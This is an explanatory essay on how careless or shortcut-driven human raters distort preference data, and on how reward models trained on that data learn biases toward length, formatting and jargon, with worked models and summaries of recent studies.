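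Speed doesn't reliably show which effect is stronger. The fastest of the seven students who compared stories was an English major and a professional reader. The researchers kept this student's choices partly for that reason, and partly because removing them changed the overall result by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as removing one of the slower students. That small change doesn't show that the choices were careful. The student's median time was too short to read both stories in full at a normal speed, though a professional may know which parts of a story can be skimmed with little loss of accuracy. But the attorneys who compared legal responses also worked fast, and many of their choices changed when the researchers reversed the lengths.

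Self-described expertise is a weaker guide to raters' accuracy than demonstrated expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared locally recruited raters with online workers who described themselves as experts in English. The task was to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The local raters were right 80.8% of the time, more often than the online workers. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 online workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Inattention was part of the problem, so knowing their employer may have helped the local raters as much as knowing grammar did.

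Existing projects cannot settle the question, because experts and generalists usually judge different material. The attorneys compared memos and analyses of court orders. The *PRIMEAPE* guidelines required generalist raters to reject any example that needed specialized knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking, so they never had to judge the hardest comparisons.

A fair test would give lawyers and other raters the same long responses, half about law and half about cooking, with planted errors such as conflicting deadlines or oven temperatures. If the lawyers caught more errors only in the legal responses, familiarity with the subject would be making the reading easier. If they caught more in both, that would suggest they read better or take more care in general. To tell which, the researcher would also have to record how much of each response the raters read.

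## What satisficing does to preference data

In preference data, some of the raters' choices follow a close reading, some are arbitrary clicks, and some go to whichever response is longer or tidier. A simple model shows how each kind of choice affects the scores a reward model learns.

### A mixture of three kinds of choice

Suppose that a share c of the choices between two responses are careful, a share u are arbitrary, and a share k follow a surface cue. The shares add up to 1, and the same rater may make all three kinds of choice in a day. The probability that a choice goes to response A is then

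P(A) = c × p + u × 0.5 + k × q

where p is the chance that a careful choice goes to A and q is the chance that a cue-led choice does.

Suppose response A is better than response B by one point of reward, so careful raters choose A 73.1% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. B is longer, so raters who rely on surface cues choose A only 30% of the time, when they go by headings or tone instead of length. A reward model trained on many such choices estimates the reward gap as ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of choices that go to A.

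| Choices | A's share | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 20% arbitrary, the rest careful | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 60% arbitrary, the rest careful | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 20% cue-led, the rest careful | 64.5% | 0.60 |
| 60% cue-led, the rest careful | 47.2% | −0.11 |

Arbitrary choices pull A's share toward 50% but never below it, so they don't change which response ranks higher. A developer can compensate by collecting more comparisons. If 20% of choices are arbitrary, it takes about 1.7 times as many comparisons to be equally sure that A is ahead.

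Arbitrary choices distort the distances between responses, because large gaps shrink more than small ones. If 20% of choices are arbitrary, a true gap of 3 in log-odds shrinks to 1.83. No measured gap can exceed 2.2, since even a response that every careful rater chooses wins only 90% of the time.

Cue-led choices can reverse the order, giving B the majority once they make up more than about 54% of the total. If the cue is stronger, so that cue-led choices favor A only 5% of the time, 34% is enough. Collecting more data does not correct the reversal. When 60% of choices are cue-led, as in the last row, a sample of 101 choices would still favor A by luck about 29% of the time, but a sample of 10,001 would almost never do so.

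Developers often collect only one choice per pair, so a reward model has to learn from patterns across many pairs. If some raters choose by a shortcut, the model learns to reward the cue they relied on. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer. If 20% of choices follow length 95% of the time and the rest split evenly, the longer response wins 59% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer response 0.36 points higher, even though careful raters don't prefer it for its length.

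A cue can also point to the better response, as length nearly always did in the attorneys' first round. If 20% of choices followed the cue, and 95% of those went to A, the better response, the inferred gap would rise from 1 to 1.24. The reward model would rank the two responses correctly but overstate the difference between them.

It would be convenient if weak satisficing produced one kind of error and strong satisficing the other, but both can produce either.

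| | Arbitrary error | Error in a consistent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak satisficing | Skim both responses and go by whatever passage catches the eye | Skim both responses and let length settle any doubt |
| Strong satisficing | Click on either response without reading | Click on the longer response without reading |

A developer who removed every choice made without reading could therefore still have biased data.

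### Why agreement is a poor test of care

Satisficers who follow the same cue can agree with each other more often than careful raters do, so a developer can't rely on agreement to measure care. Two careful raters agree on the example pair if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or about 61%. Two raters who each follow the same cue 95% of the time agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%. If satisficing only added arbitrary choices, careful raters would agree more than satisficers, and a developer could use agreement to measure care.

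Low agreement is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's raters only about 63% of the time on its public preference dataset. That is close to how often two careful raters would agree if every pair resembled the example.

In a mixed group, agreement on this pair first falls and then rises as more raters follow the cue. Agreement is lowest, at 50%, when 34% of raters follow it. When 68% do, agreement is back at 61%, the same as in a group of careful raters, but the majority now prefers the worse response. A project that dismissed the raters who disagreed most with the others would then lose mainly careful raters.

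Survey researchers face a similar problem with reliability. They often ask several questions about the same thing and check whether the answers go together. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for questions with equal spread is

α = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.2 have an alpha of 0.71. Suppose a fifth of the participants instead give one rating to all ten questions, with the same average and spread as everyone else. The average correlation rises to 0.36 and alpha to 0.85, so the survey looks more reliable. If that fifth answered each question at random, again with the same average and spread, alpha would fall to 0.66.

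Hamby and Taylor (2016), in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, tested whether satisficing has this effect. They surveyed university students and members of a paid survey website, half of whom had college degrees, and randomly assigned participants to formats that presumably differed in difficulty. They expected satisficing to raise alpha, as well as correlations between measures of the same trait, which should be high (convergent validity), and between measures of different traits, which should be low (discriminant validity).

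The results matched these expectations. Satisficing in the first part of the study was associated with higher reliability and better convergent validity in the second part, but worse discriminant validity. Difficulty and motivation both predicted satisficing. Measuring satisficing in one part and its consequences in another avoids some of the circularity in this literature. But Hamby and Taylor randomized the format, not satisficing, so people who satisficed may have differed in other ways.

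Satisficing does not always inflate correlations between questions. *Response Speed and Response Consistency as Mutually Validating Indicators of Data Quality* (2017) found that careless answering often increased these correlations, but consistency dropped sharply when people spent less than a second on each question. In two studies of college students, *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* found that removing satisficers strengthened some correlations and weakened others. SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of workplace psychologists, warns that low effort can lower alpha.

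These mixed results make sense if some people repeat one answer and others answer at random. Even random answers can inflate a correlation. For example, most people score low on both depression and psychopathy, while people who answer at random score near the middle of both scales. Including the random answers makes the two traits look related.

Discriminant validity has no direct equivalent when raters only choose between A and B. But if they also score accuracy, completeness and tone separately, unusually high correlations between those scores could be a sign that all of them reflect one overall impression or one cue.

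### Do reward models learn raters' shortcuts?

The responses people choose can be, on average, only slightly longer than the ones they reject. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Most pairs differed little in length, so we can learn little from these averages about how raters choose when one response is much longer.

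*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared such skews with what reward models learn. The study examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite responses to add padding, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. For 100 pairs per feature, they compared the preferences of reward models trained on the collection with the majority choice of three people on each pair. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

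The raters in this test had less reason to satisfice than most raters do. For four of the five features, each person judged at most three pairs and had to justify every choice in writing. The gap between them and the reward models would therefore fit the idea that the models learned from less careful raters.

But the results for individual features don't follow that pattern neatly. The choices in the training data favored structure much more than jargon, yet reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, because people liked structure too. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half. A reward model can evidently exaggerate a small skew in its training data or get a preference from elsewhere, such as its underlying language model.

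Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used math problems to separate length from correctness. For each problem, they had a language model write an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

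All five reward models they tested failed, but in different directions. The oldest did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, and usually preferred the correct solution once it was padded. Several newer models penalized padding so much that they preferred the short incorrect solution more often than the padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

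One of the newer models still tended to score longer responses higher on a general benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27. A correlation between length and score therefore does not by itself establish a length bias.

To reduce the bias, the researchers found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that best separated padded from concise solutions, and removed it. In the oldest model, this cut the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on the benchmark across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A developer can use this method to remove much of a known bias without finding out which raters caused it, although it did not work well for flattery.

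Training a language model can make a small bias much more visible. If length earns a bonus of 0.36 points, adding paragraphs may raise the score more easily than correcting a legal deadline. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew in preference data. It also warns that correcting one bias can redirect training toward another.

Nobody in these experiments recorded how the original raters worked, so a reward model's preference for lists could come from raters who skimmed or from careful raters who found lists easier to use.

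### How much noise reward models tolerate

To study noise, researchers usually swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a standard protocol. Swapping 10% of choices has the same effect as replacing 20% with arbitrary clicks, because half of the clicks happen to match the choices they replace.

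Wu did this with Anthropic's public dataset. He trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons and tested them on 8,552 that he left unchanged. The table shows results for the smaller of two models.

| Choices swapped | Equivalent share of arbitrary choices | Fall in accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
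| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

Accuracy, meaning how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score, fell by less than five points even when the noise was equivalent to 60% of raters clicking arbitrarily. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was far more sensitive, halving at 16% swaps for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one. The mixture model predicts this contrast, because arbitrary choices shrink gaps without reversing the order.

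It doesn't predict the last column. Random swaps contain no preference for length, yet scores correlated more strongly with length as swaps increased from 0% to 30%. At 50%, the correlation in the table fell because the scores bunched together, but the rank correlation between score and length reached 0.39. Wu suggests that reward models rely more on surface features when the choices carry less information. If so, arbitrary choices could contribute to a length bias even when no rater used length as a cue.

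*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar tolerance for random labels in a larger reward model. When 25% of the labels were random, the model remained competitive on two benchmarks with one trained on the original data, but it learned essentially nothing when all the labels were random.

Errors do more damage when they affect close pairs. In two further tests, Wu swapped the choices in either the clearest 30% of comparisons or the closest 30%. The smaller model's preference differed from that of a model trained on the original data in 23% of test pairs when he swapped the clearest comparisons and in 40% when he swapped the closest. Raters are also more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but those who guess would reverse only about half of these choices, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

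Estimates of the noise in real preference data vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual share of flipped choices at 5% to 20%. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimates of 15% to almost 42% for open datasets, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for Anthropic's public dataset.

The last figure cannot represent purely random flips. If 39% of choices were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of new choices, but Wu's smaller model matched about 67%. Either the estimate is too high or some of the errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* itself argues that noise is greater for complex or ambiguous prompts.

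### Are ordinary noise models and large samples enough?

There is a good case that satisficing does little harm to preference data. Reward models tolerate many arbitrary choices with little loss in accuracy. There is also some reassuring evidence from surveys. In *The Impact of Unmotivated Questionnaire Respondents on Data Quality*, Vriesema and Gehlbach studied a survey of 409,721 students in grades 2 to 12 and found that satisficing was common but affected data quality less than they had expected.

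A developer who knows the error rate can also correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a correction for a training method that learns directly from preference comparisons, and the same formula works for a reward model:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice − ε × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the share of flipped choices. In the earlier example with a predicted gap of 1, the penalties were 0.31 for a choice of A and 1.31 for a choice of B. With ε = 0.1, they become 0.19 and 1.44. When the true choice is A, 90% of the recorded choices are A and 10% are B, so the average penalty is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44, or 0.31, the same as without noise. At ε = 0.5, the formula divides by zero because the choices no longer contain any information.

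The correction assumes that every choice is equally likely to be flipped, which is roughly true of arbitrary clicks but not of cue-led choices. In the earlier example, the longer of two equally good responses wins 59% of the time. A developer who assumes 10% random flips would correct that share to (0.59 − 0.1)/0.8, or 61%. The bonus for length would rise from 0.36 to 0.46, because the correction magnifies all consistent preferences, including those that come from shortcuts.

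Relabeling suspicious choices carries a similar risk. In two datasets, *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 20% to 25% of human choices that a model scored as wrong, and the language models trained on the revised data improved more. This suggests many of those choices were errors. But if the scoring model favors length, the procedure would also reverse careful choices of a shorter response.

More flexible noise models let the error rate depend on the comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability of a flip from features such as length, and in experiments its method held up better than competing methods as flips became more common. The researchers knew the true flipping probabilities in these experiments, so they could check the estimates against them. With real raters, we can't tell from the choices alone whether they prefer longer responses or are using length as a shortcut.

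Choices that go against a cue provide a partial check for satisficing. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made of cases where people rejected a longer or more heavily formatted response, drawn from a dataset of 140,000 human preferences on a public comparison site. A rater who always picked the longer response would not have rejected the longer ones. But raters who click arbitrarily also often go against the cue, so not all of these choices are careful.

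Wu sees a deeper problem in raters constructing their preferences as they work, which produces systematic errors that averaging cannot remove. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar argument, using inconsistent ratings as evidence. Wu had 50 people on Prolific compare responses and then justify some of their choices. In four comparisons each, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected only 9% of the time, and 21% of the justifications praised or described something in the substituted response. This suggests that many people held their preferences loosely, or remembered little of what they had read. It doesn't show that their original choices were wrong, because the substitution came afterward.

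As with a confident tone, a developer could find out how much of a length preference comes from shortcuts by giving some randomly chosen raters a reason to read closely. Suppose longer responses win 59% of ordinary comparisons between equally good responses, but only 50% of the closely read ones. The bonus of 0.36 would then come from shortcuts, and the developer could subtract it. If longer responses won 59% of both, the raters would probably prefer them even when reading closely, and the developer would have to decide whether to train for that preference.
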